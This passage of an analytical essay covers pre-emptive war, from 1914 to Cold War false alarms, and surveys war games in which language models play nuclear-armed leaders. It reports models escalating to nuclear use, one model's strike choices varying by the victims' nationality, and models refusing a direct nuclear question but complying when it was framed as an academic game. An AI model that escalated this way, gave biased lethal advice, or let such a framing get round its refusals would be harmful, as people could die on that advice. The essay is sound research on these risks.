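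Autonomous weapons could make this argument more common. If drones lead to more small clashes, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect, more rivals will have recently exchanged fire. A government that wanted to attack before its rival grew stronger could then point to a recent clash and claim to be continuing an old war.

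## What past conventional and nuclear crises show

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for wars started by fear of a surprise attack and found only three, which suggests that such wars are rare.

### How often states attack out of fear

Reiter used a standard list of wars between states since 1816 in which at least 1,000 people died in battle. He called a war pre-emptive if the attacker started it mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. This definition excludes wars started because a state saw a good moment to take territory or feared being weaker in ten years' time. According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, the three wars that met his definition were the First World War, China's attack on United Nations forces in Korea in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. That is about 4% of the roughly 70 wars on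 the list.

Reiter thinks pre-emptive wars are rare because leaders know that a crisis can push them into striking first, so they use diplomacy to avoid wars they do not want. Striking first also does political damage, since allies and neutral states may treat the attacker as the aggressor. A government planning an attack usually hides its preparations, so the victim seldom gets a chance to pre-empt. The Carnegie Council adds that rivals are rarely certain whether the other side is mobilising to attack or to defend itself. In some formal models, this doubt makes both sides more afraid until they attack, but in practice it seems more often to have made governments wait.

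According to RAND, Van Evera thinks there were more than three pre-emptive wars and points out that the few on Reiter's list were devastating. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a paper from the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, suggests that scholars undercount them because they are reluctant to accept that dictators have real fears or that democracies plan to start wars. It also argues that a leader who believes war is inevitable sees little difference between pre-emption and prevention.

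Whether some cases are included also depends on what counts as a war. Germany invaded Norway in April 1940 while Britain was preparing to mine Norwegian waters and then occupy part of the country. RAND considers the invasion partly pre-emptive, but it is part of the Second World War in the standard list, so it doesn't appear separately in a count of wars. Reiter includes China's entry into the Korean War, even though that war was also already under way.

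Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, got a much higher figure from a similar list of 79 wars between 1816 and 1997. He used databases that record which side attacked and which side wanted to change the existing order. He assumed that a state content with that order acted out of fear if it attacked a challenger.

| Who attacked whom | Number of wars | Pre-emptive or preventive? |
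|---|---|---|
| A challenger attacked a contented state | 53 | No |
| A contented state attacked a challenger | 15 | Yes |
| A challenger attacked another challenger | 9 | Perhaps |
| A contented state attacked another contented state | 2 | Probably |

Counting only the 15 clear cases gives 19%, and adding the 11 uncertain ones gives 33%. Lindley's best estimate, based on relative strength, is 29%. Contented states that attacked challengers had, on average, 45% of the two sides' combined power, while challengers that attacked contented states had 70%. The attackers in the uncertain wars, as a group, looked more like the contented states, so he counts eight of the 11 as driven by fear. This inference from averages is shaky, as he partly concedes.

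Lindley's figure doesn't refute Reiter's, because it combines pre-emptive and preventive wars. He could not separate them because the databases don't record how soon an attacker expected trouble. His rule also counts some odd cases, such as the American war in Vietnam. Of Reiter's three cases, only the Six-Day War meets Lindley's strictest test, because the databases treat Austria-Hungary as a challenger in 1914 and don't list China's entry into Korea as a separate war. Another of his results suggests that striking first out of fear is risky. The contented states won only seven of their 15 wars, while the challengers won 35 of their 53.

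Both scholars started from wars that happened, so neither could measure how often fear of attack nearly caused one. A low count of wars caused by that fear may mean that the pressure to strike first is usually weak. It may also mean that governments recognised the danger and spent heavily to reduce it, as the nuclear powers did. In that case, new weapons could bring the danger back.

### 1914 and the faith in attack

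In 1914 an army needed days or weeks to call up its reservists and carry them to the frontier by rail. Germany faced France in the west and Russia in the east, and its generals doubted that they could beat both at once. They planned to defeat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still assembling its army, and then move their troops east. If Russia mobilised first, each day of its head start left Germany less time to defeat France. France's commander, Joseph Joffre, warned his government on 31 July that every day's delay in calling up reservists would mean giving up 15 to 20 km of territory.

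The crisis had begun on 28 June, when a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month later. Russia, Serbia's protector, ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and invaded Belgium on 4 August to reach France.

Van Evera (1984) points out in *The Cult of the Offensive* that governments can pre-empt by mobilising as well as by attacking. He argues that the incentive depends on how secretly a state can move, how much moving first changes the ratio of forces, and how much territory the new ratio lets it take or hold. Moving first gains nothing if secrecy is impossible, the ratio would not change, or the change would not help anyone take or hold ground. In 1914, he argues, Europeans greatly exaggerated how much ground a small lead would win, because they believed that attackers had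 the advantage. This belief, the "cult of the offensive", made each day seem vital. Germany attacked the Belgian fortress city of Liège at the very start of the war, apparently to forestall Belgian preparations to defend it.

Some of the reasoning behind the cult of the offensive was poor. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, tried to prove mathematically that better guns favour the attacker, but his example only showed the advantage of having more men. He supposed that 2,000 men attack 1,000. If everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders, and if everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. The ratio is two to one in both cases, and the larger force would have the same surplus if it were defending. Foch also left out trenches, which protect defenders while attackers cross open ground.

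Jack Snyder, another political scientist, blamed the military organisations themselves. He argued that generals believed in attack partly because offensive plans promised them a quick victory, justified large armies and gave civilians less reason to interfere.

The fighting soon proved them wrong. On 22 August 1914 alone, about 27,000 French soldiers died, most of them in failed attacks. In September, French and British troops stopped the German advance at the Marne. Germany did gain from moving early, holding most of Belgium and a valuable part of northern France for four years. But it did not get the quick victory that had made the plan seem worth the risk.

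Critics doubt that fear of losing this race caused the war. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued from the 1960s onwards that Germany's leaders wanted the war. Van Evera, in *Origins of World War I, Part II*, summarises Fischer's followers as arguing that Germany sought the war, that its actions caused it, or both. There is also good evidence of a preventive motive. German generals expected Russia's army and railways to improve greatly by about 1917, and preferred to fight before then. In that case, the crisis gave Germany an opportunity to fight, and pre-emption explains little of its decision to do so.

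Marc Trachtenberg, an American historian, rejects the idea that military timetables took the decision away from politicians. In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), he argues that the politicians fully understood that general mobilisation would probably mean war. Russia's leaders ordered it after concluding that war was almost unavoidable, and being ready first became so important only at that point. He also criticises German leaders for showing little interest in a political solution until the end. An H-Diplo/ISSF commentary on his work replies that governments often bargain this way, because the danger of war makes the other side compromise.

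Fearon's view that military pressures arose late in the crisis fits Trachtenberg's account better than Van Evera's. Timetables probably had more effect on what kind of war it would be than on whether there would be one. On 1 August a telegram from London seemed to promise that France would stay neutral, so the Kaiser told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The year before, his staff had abandoned its plan for a war in the east alone. The Kaiser halted the advance in the west, but German infantry had already seized a railway station in neutral Luxembourg, and a second group had to drive there to tell them it was a mistake. London corrected the misunderstanding that night, and the invasion went ahead.

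### Korea in 1950

By October 1950 American and South Korean troops were advancing through North Korea towards the Chinese border. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if the Americans crossed the 38th parallel, the old border between the two Koreas. Officials in Washington thought he was bluffing.

Chinese troops began to cross into Korea on 19 October, marching at night and hiding by day. By late November about 300,000 were there, far more than the American commander, Douglas MacArthur, believed. Their main offensive drove the UN forces out of North Korea within weeks and took Seoul in January 1951. Secrecy made the first blow very effective, but the advantage soon faded. UN forces retook Seoul in March, and the war ended in 1953 close to where it had started. China puts its own dead at more than 180,000.

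China's intervention in Korea in 1950 is a weaker example of pre-emption than Israel's attack in 1967. President Truman had no plan to invade China. Mao Zedong feared an American presence on his border, but his reasoning was mostly preventive. He expected a conflict with the United States sooner or later and preferred to fight it in Korea while he still had an ally there. The historian Chen Jian found that Mao also wanted to advance revolution in Asia, and that China had begun to prepare in the summer, well before American troops neared the border.

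### Israel in 1967 and 1973

In late May 1967 Egypt had a large army in the Sinai, and Jordan had just joined its alliance. Israel had called up so many reservists that much of its economy had stopped, and it could not keep them in uniform for long. Its generals wanted to attack before Egypt did. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol held them back while American diplomats tried to reopen the Straits of Tiran. The cabinet voted for war on 4 June, after the head of Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, returned from Washington believing the Americans would not object.

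The next morning Israel sent almost all of its roughly 200 combat aircraft against Egypt's airfields and kept only 12 to defend its skies. The pilots flew low to avoid radar and arrived after Egypt's dawn patrols had landed. They bombed the runways to stop Egyptian aircraft from taking off, then destroyed the aircraft on the ground. The historian Michael Oren puts Egypt's losses that day at 286 of its 420 combat aircraft. Israel also destroyed Jordan's small air force and about two-thirds of Syria's. It lost about 20 aircraft.

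These figures show how much a surprise attack can achieve against aircraft parked in the open, but they are less useful for judging how much Israel's chances of winning depended on striking first. President Johnson had told Israel's foreign minister that American intelligence unanimously expected Israel to beat Egypt even if Egypt attacked. If that was right, p_f and p_s in Fearon's model were both close to 1, and striking first mainly gave Israel a shorter war with fewer Israeli dead. But Israeli leaders could not be sure the estimate was right, and if it was wrong, relying on it might have meant the end of their country.

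Egypt's commanders planned to attack Israel in late May 1967, but President Nasser called off the attack after warnings from Washington and Moscow. Menachem Begin, who was in the Israeli cabinet that June, said in 1982 that Egypt's troop movements did not prove that Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him.

In 1973 Israel had much better evidence of an imminent attack and chose not to strike. Early on 6 October, Mossad's best Egyptian source warned that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, asked for permission to bomb Syria first. Prime Minister Golda Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, refused. Meir expected to need American weapons and feared that Washington would withhold them if Israel seemed to have started the war. Israel also had more room to absorb an attack because it held the Sinai and the Golan Heights,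 which it had captured in 1967.

Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, four hours earlier than Israel expected. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in less than three weeks, and Israel lost about 100 aircraft. Nobody knows how many of these losses a first strike would have prevented. Most of Israel's reservists were still at home because the government had mobilised them too late, and an air strike that morning could not have changed that. Egypt had also built concrete shelters for its aircraft since 1967. When Israeli aircraft attacked Syria's anti-aircraft missiles on 7 October, they destroyed only one battery, and Israel lost six aircraft. By waiting, Israel kept American support, and a large airlift of weapons began a week later. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, said that Israel would not have received so much as a nail if it had struck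 first.

Ellsberg's threshold leaves out political damage like this. In his formula, a leader who is certain of an attack should strike first if waiting would leave her at all worse off. Suppose striking first would also lose her the support of her allies, whether or not the alarm is real, and call that loss A. As before, C is the loss from a needless war and L is the loss from waiting when the attack is real. Striking first then looks better only if the chance of an attack exceeds (C + A) ÷ (C + L). If C and L are equal and A is half as large, the threshold rises from 50% to 75%. If A is as large as L, she gains nothing by striking first even when she is certain of an attack. RAND uses the 1973 decision as an example of political damage that outweighed a considerable military advantage.

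### Bombers that invited attack

In the early 1950s, bombers were the only American weapons that could deliver a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and many would have operated from bases close to it. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, warned that in a crisis, Soviet leaders who expected an American attack might bomb these bases first to limit the damage, even if they did not want a war. The bombers therefore threatened the Soviet Union but were not a reliable deterrent.

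Vulnerable bombers also tempted their commander to strike first. In *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), the journalist Fred Kaplan describes a conversation in 1957 between a government adviser and Curtis LeMay, the general who had built up the American bomber force. LeMay said that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. When the adviser objected that this was not national policy, LeMay replied that it was his policy.

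The Soviet Union probably could not have carried out a disarming strike in those years, since it had few bombers that could reach the United States. But Wohlstetter's warnings helped persuade the Air Force to keep its bombers at home and use foreign bases mainly for refuelling. The Air Force also adopted a procedure he had proposed, later known as "fail-safe", in which bombers would take off on a warning, fly to a set point and turn back unless they received an order to continue. This let a leader protect the bombers without starting a war. Launching missiles on a warning would not allow this, because they cannot be called back.

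### Cuba in 1962

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Most of his advisers at first wanted to bomb the sites before the missiles were ready, which would have been a preventive attack. Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him that the Air Force could at best destroy 90% of the missiles it knew about. About 36 medium-range missiles had reached the island, so three or four would have survived even if the Americans had found them all. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead.

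Kennedy also had time to change his mind. In a television interview that December, he said that if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours, he probably would not have chosen as prudently.

During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had thousands of strategic warheads and the Soviet Union had a few hundred. An American first strike might have destroyed most of the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States, but even a few surviving weapons could have destroyed American cities, so the advantage was of little use to Kennedy. Near the end of the crisis, Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and urged him to launch a nuclear first strike if the Americans invaded the island. Khrushchev refused because such a strike would have started a nuclear world war.

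Subordinates came closer to starting a war than either leader did. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. American plans called for an attack on the missile site responsible, but Kennedy decided to wait. The same day, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. An officer aboard later said that the captain, who had lost contact with Moscow and thought war might have begun, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped persuade him to surface. Other members of the crew have disputed how close the captain came to firing.

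On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Neither leader was sure he could control events for much longer, which gave both a strong reason to settle.

### False alarms and the scare of 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Test data that simulated an attack had got into the live warning system. Bomber and missile crews went on alert, and fighters took off. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, but the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles and recognised the false alarm within about six minutes. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused another false alarm.

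On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He didn't fully trust the new system, and he thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Ground radars later detected no missiles. The false alarm was caused by sunlight reflected off high clouds, much like the glint in Altmann and Sauer's scenario of two swarms.

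Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors could have waited for radar confirmation, so the frequent popular claim that he saved the world probably goes too far. But US-Soviet relations were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people aboard. If Petrov had reported the alarm as real, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide how to respond.

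Petrov relied on his knowledge of what a sensible American attack would look like, which was not part of the satellite system. A programmer could give a swarm a similar rule, such as ignoring very small attacks, but an enemy who learned of the rule could begin with a small attack.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its commanders practised requesting and ordering the use of nuclear weapons. Since 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had been looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. During the exercise, Soviet forces put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert and prepared them to carry nuclear weapons.

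Historians disagree about how dangerous the 1983 Able Archer scare was. In 1984 American intelligence analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had not really expected an attack. In 1990 a presidential advisory board took the scare much more seriously, writing in a secret review that the United States might unintentionally have put relations "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles, who used Eastern European archives, argued in 2020 that Soviet-bloc intelligence had recognised Able Archer as an exercise. The evidence that some forces went on alert is much stronger than the evidence that Soviet leaders came close to ordering an attack.

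The American response probably mattered. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, noticed the unusual Soviet activity and advised against raising the alert of American forces. A matching alert would have given Soviet officers another sign that an attack was coming, and they might have responded with further preparations. The 1990 review concluded that Perroots had made a lucky decision without knowing how worried the Soviets might be. Software that automatically matched a rival's alert level would have raised the American alert, and the result might have been worse.

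### How nuclear powers made waiting safer

Both superpowers spent heavily so that their leaders would not have to act on the first alarm. The American submarine *George Washington* began the first patrol with Polaris missiles in November 1960. An attack on the United States could not destroy missiles hidden in the ocean, so the president could wait for proof of an attack before retaliating. From 1962 the Air Force put Minuteman missiles in underground silos, far enough apart that one Soviet warhead could not destroy two of them. When more accurate missiles made silos vulnerable again, both sides prepared to launch on warning.

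The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". It entered service in 1985. Retired Soviet officers say leaders would have switched it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the military high command, authority would have passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit firing orders to any surviving missiles. According to most accounts, Soviet officials considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

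Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on Soviet nuclear command systems, argued that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even if he died could wait to see whether an alarm was real. This is probably the best Cold War argument that automation can reduce the pressure to fire. But no crisis tested the system, and an accidental nuclear explosion combined with a communications failure could have met some of its conditions for launch. Moscow also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not discourage the Americans from trying to kill Soviet leaders in a first strike.

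### How far the comparison with autonomous weapons goes

Nuclear weapons made leaders unusually cautious because even a successful first strike might leave their own cities in ruins. The peaceful outcome of the Cuban missile crisis is therefore weak evidence that governments would show the same restraint with drones. The Israeli cases are closer to drone warfare in this respect because both governments could imagine fighting and surviving the war, but less destructive weapons also make mistakes easier to survive.

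Most Cold War planning concerned two superpowers, a single pair of rivals. Six states form 15 pairs, and 16 states form 120. If each pair had a 0.1% chance of a pre-emptive war each year, 16 states would have about an 11% chance of at least one such war each year. The real risk would be far lower, since most pairs of states have no serious dispute. Alliances can also spread a war to countries outside the original quarrel, as they did in 1914, when Russia's mobilisation against Austria-Hungary led to a German attack on Belgium.

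Autonomous weapons would be harder to monitor than most of these older forces. A rival cannot see a software update the way it could see the mobilisation of 1914, so in Van Evera's terms, a state could move first in greater secrecy. China's advance into Korea shows how much secrecy can add to a first strike. A state can still misjudge preparations that it sees. Israel saw Egyptian and Syrian forces gathering in 1973, but its intelligence chiefs thought war was unlikely until almost the last moment.

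The difference in speed is greater still. Eshkol had about three weeks in 1967, Kennedy had 13 days, Meir had a morning and Petrov had a few minutes. They all used the time to judge things that a sensor could not detect, such as whether an ally would help or whether a rival would attack in that way. Two swarms that could destroy each other in seconds would leave no time for this, so leaders would have to make the important choices before the crisis, as Germany's did in its railway plan. But software is much easier to change than a timetable for thousands of trains. A government could order its drones to pull back or hold their fire with a single message, as long as they could still receive it.

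## What war games and experiments have found

Two states with large autonomous forces have never faced each other in a crisis, so researchers have studied hypothetical crises instead. They have put officers and officials in charge of imaginary governments, surveyed voters and members of parliament about imaginary threats, and had language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) play national leaders. Most of these studies measured how far a crisis escalated, and very few gave participants a reason to strike first out of fear.

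### Games with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes the war game closest to this subject, a RAND game about a future crisis in the Pacific. In the game, which had no comparison group, China, the United States and American allies had uncrewed forces with adjustable autonomy. Players gave their machines more freedom to fire in order to show resolve, and the machines' speed then led to escalation that the players had not intended. The report also concludes that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones.

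The game produced a small flash war. But the people who run a war game decide how its imaginary machines behave, so the escalation partly reflects their assumptions. Nobody played the same crisis with ordinary weapons, so we can't tell how much of the escalation autonomy caused. Players also expected their autonomy settings to work as signals to a rival, but a real rival could not see those settings. According to DefenceTalk's summary of the report, deterrence used to be largely about humans trying to understand other humans, and machines have added to what each side must understand.

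In early 2023, CSIS ran crisis games that its paper *Algorithmic Stability* describes as a randomised controlled trial. The players, who had at least ten years' experience in national security, received varying amounts of information about how far a rival great power had built AI into its national security system. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the strategy they chose. If doubts about a rival's machines made governments much more willing to attack, some effect should have appeared. But AI in a rival's bureaucracy is a vaguer danger than a swarm that could destroy a country's forces in seconds, and games like these rarely have enough groups to detect a modest effect.

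In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) had national security professionals play nearly identical crises in which an enemy shot down one of their aircraft, which had a crew in some games and was a drone in the others. Players who lost a drone escalated less, as he recounts in War on the Rocks, and he checked the result with a survey experiment. The result is consistent with a real case from June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved air strikes in response but called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

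Those drones had pilots on the ground, and the players were deciding how to respond to an attack, not whether to launch one. Still, if destroying a rival's drones provokes only a mild response, a leader has less to lose by doing it on a false alarm. If the harm from a needless attack (C in Ellsberg's formula) equals the harm from waiting too long (L), she attacks once the chance of a real attack exceeds 50%. If a milder response halves C, her threshold falls to 33%. L might fall too, since she too would lose only machines, but it would stay high if those machines made up most of her striking power.

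The best test of pre-emption with human players concerns cyberattacks. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a crisis game with 580 players, including military officers, officials and academics from many countries. Some groups learned that their own nuclear command system had a weakness an enemy might exploit. Some had a way to disable the enemy's system. The researchers wanted to know whether uncertainty about the technology would lead players to pre-empt or hold back, and whether certainty would lead them to attack the enemy's forces.

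Confidence was more dangerous than fear of a cyber weakness, which gave players no immediate incentive to strike first. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that many groups that could attack the enemy's command system did so, and that in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. Schneider and colleagues also found that vulnerable players were drawn to pre-delegation and automation, much as Horowitz expects governments to be if they doubt their second-strike capability.

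This counts against the simplest version of use-or-lose pressure, because players who feared for their forces looked for ways to make sure they could retaliate. Those most tempted to attack thought they could get away with it. However, an attack that relies on a cyber weakness may fail, while a swarm a few kilometres away is a much more definite threat. Firing nuclear weapons first also invites a nuclear reply, which should make players more cautious than they would be with drones.

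Schneider (2026) argues that command networks that send everything through a few central points are efficient, but give an enemy a reason to escalate deliberately by attacking those points. If one control station directs a whole swarm, an enemy has a similar reason to hit the station first.

### A survey on automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a nuclear threat becomes more believable when a computer will carry it out. The idea comes from the game of chicken. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine might gain the same advantage, because the machine would fire even if doing so were suicidal.

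The scenario is set in 2030, when Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In the first version, President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Respondents then read a second version, in which he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignores the warning. In one form of this threat, Putin keeps the final decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect a NATO attack. British and American intelligence confirm that this system is on.

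The participants were 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024. Each member of the public read one of the two nuclear threats, while the MPs read both in random order.

In the first group, automation raised the perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat by about 12 percentage points and the perceived chance of an accidental launch by 13 points. The share "strongly opposed" to crossing Putin's line rose from 11% to 20%. The wording may have contributed to these effects, because it told respondents that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement for the second group. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

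The MPs' answers were different:

| MPs' average estimate | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Chance of an accidental launch | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Neither difference between the last two columns is statistically significant, but the MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when a computer would decide, a difference of ten or eleven people out of 117. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a new technology, or may have thought an automated system would give them a better excuse for backing down. In their summary, they call the automated threats more credible, which is true of the public but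 not of the MPs.

The survey did not ask about striking first, but it has two implications for it. The first is that an invader could use an automated threat to keep its victim's allies out of the war. Suppose the invader expects to win 90% of the time if the allies stay out and 30% if they intervene, and puts the chance of intervention at 50%. Its chance of winning is then 60%. If automation makes intervention nine percentage points less likely, that chance rises to about 65%. This raises p_f in Fearon's model, and if the threat does nothing for a state that is attacked first, the first-strike advantage grows by the same amount. However, a hypothetical vote by MPs is a poor forecast of what NATO would do.

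The second implication concerns fear of accidents. Suppose a leader would strike if the chance of being hit first exceeded 20%, and she sees a 10% chance of an accidental attack from a rival with human control. Adding the public's 13-point difference would raise that to 23%, but adding the MPs' difference of less than two points would keep it below 12%. She would also need some hope of disabling the automated system before it fired. She might have that against a swarm on a nearby island, but nobody could have it against an arsenal the size of Russia's.

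### Language models as heads of government

The first simulations with language models used systems that are now obsolete. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models run invented nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some of their stated reasons referred to deterrence and first-strike tactics. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive.

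In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose one, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. At nuclear levels, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would make an action more severe than the one chosen, and only the side that had chosen it knew this was an accident.

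At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. A model chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the accident rule raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved making concessions.

The deliberate attack happened in a scenario about fear of a first strike. Gemini launched everything on the fourth turn, writing that "the window for preemptive action is closing". But Payne had already given the models that reasoning in the prompt, telling them that the opponent might launch within hours, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". The scenario can therefore show whether a model will act on a first-strike advantage described to it, but not whether such an advantage exists or whether a model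 would assume one without being told.

Even with that prompt, the models did not all behave alike. Claude opened one of these games by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. It pointed out that another part of its briefing rated the intelligence as only "moderate with significant gaps", and that acting on bad intelligence could cause the war it was trying to prevent. It escalated later in the game and won.

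The scoring encouraged escalation too. Whichever side took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The game then ended, so the winner never faced the consequences that a government would normally face after using nuclear weapons to win territory. Payne also reports a modest advantage for the side cast as the aggressor, which won ten of the 18 games between different models. That is very weak evidence, because a fair coin would come up heads at least ten times in 18 tosses about 41% of the time. Both sides also moved at the same time, so the aggressor was not really striking first.

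GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost every open-ended game against another model but won three-quarters of those with a deadline. A leader who expects to lose on a fixed date has good reason to gamble before then, as in Powell's model of a declining state. But Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

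League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result from a similar crisis. Their models could write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and at first set their own goals. Two nuclear-armed nations with a border dispute avoided war, even after the researchers gave one of them extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had proposed another explanation in *War on the Rocks*: models learn from writing about strategy that contains far more about coercion than about calming a crisis.

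A much larger study shows that a single run can mislead. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country was deciding and how the prompt described the danger, producing 9,514 prompts, and asked each one five times. All five answers to an escalation prompt were the same only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

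The models chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of their answers about escalation. GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games. Some of that gap arises because a game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance each turn would lead to nuclear use in about 27% of them. The rest probably comes from other differences between the studies, such as a rival that keeps escalating and a score to win.

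Changing which country the models advised had a larger effect than making the situation sound more desperate. The models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by four to eight percentage points. Jensen and colleagues point out that some differences between countries may be sensible, since real nuclear policies differ. They have no human answers to compare with the models'.

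The language of a prompt can also affect what a model recommends. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same nine-round history of a dispute and changed only the language of the prompt. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the researcher called it an academic game. Only one side had nuclear weapons, so the experiment did not test whether models would strike out of fear of a nuclear attack.

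The newest models have had only informal tests. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked several models whether to destroy an enemy missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their country's civilians. The strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. This scenario involves pre-emption within a war, with no doubt about the enemy's intentions. Grok, Mistral, GPT and Kimi chose to strike most of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. When Fitoussi had it play both countries in the same crisis, it chose to strike ten times out of 12 as the United States and never as China.

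This is one blogger's experiment, and he did not find the pattern in the larger Opus 5.5. But it suggests that two governments advised by the same system might get different advice, and that each might wrongly assume the other's AI was as cautious as its own. Formal models of crises leave out this problem.

Few governments are likely to let any of these models decide on war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use, and Scale AI, which helped build the nuclear benchmark, says in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that AI should not make nuclear decisions. A model that changes its answer when someone repeats the question would also be hard to trust or plan around. Models could still influence a decision by writing the assessments and options that leaders read. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) argues that war games run with language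 models should not inform policy without an auditable safety case. One of his worries is that a model acting as referee can escalate the game through its rulings on what happened.

These models are also not much like the software in an autonomous weapon. The software in the Russian drones sent to Zaporizhzhia recognised targets but did not reason about a rival's credibility. The simulations are therefore better evidence of the advice a leader might receive in a crisis than of what a swarm would do.

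### What bears on striking first

Schneider and colleagues' games are the strongest direct evidence on pre-emption, and they suggest that fear alone seldom makes people attack. The CSIS result suggests the same. The RAND game shows that machines could start fighting without anyone deciding to pre-empt, but it was one game with no control. Lin-Greenberg's games concern retaliation, and the survey concerns giving in to threats. Payne's first-strike scenario is about pre-emption, but it assumed much of what it would need to test.

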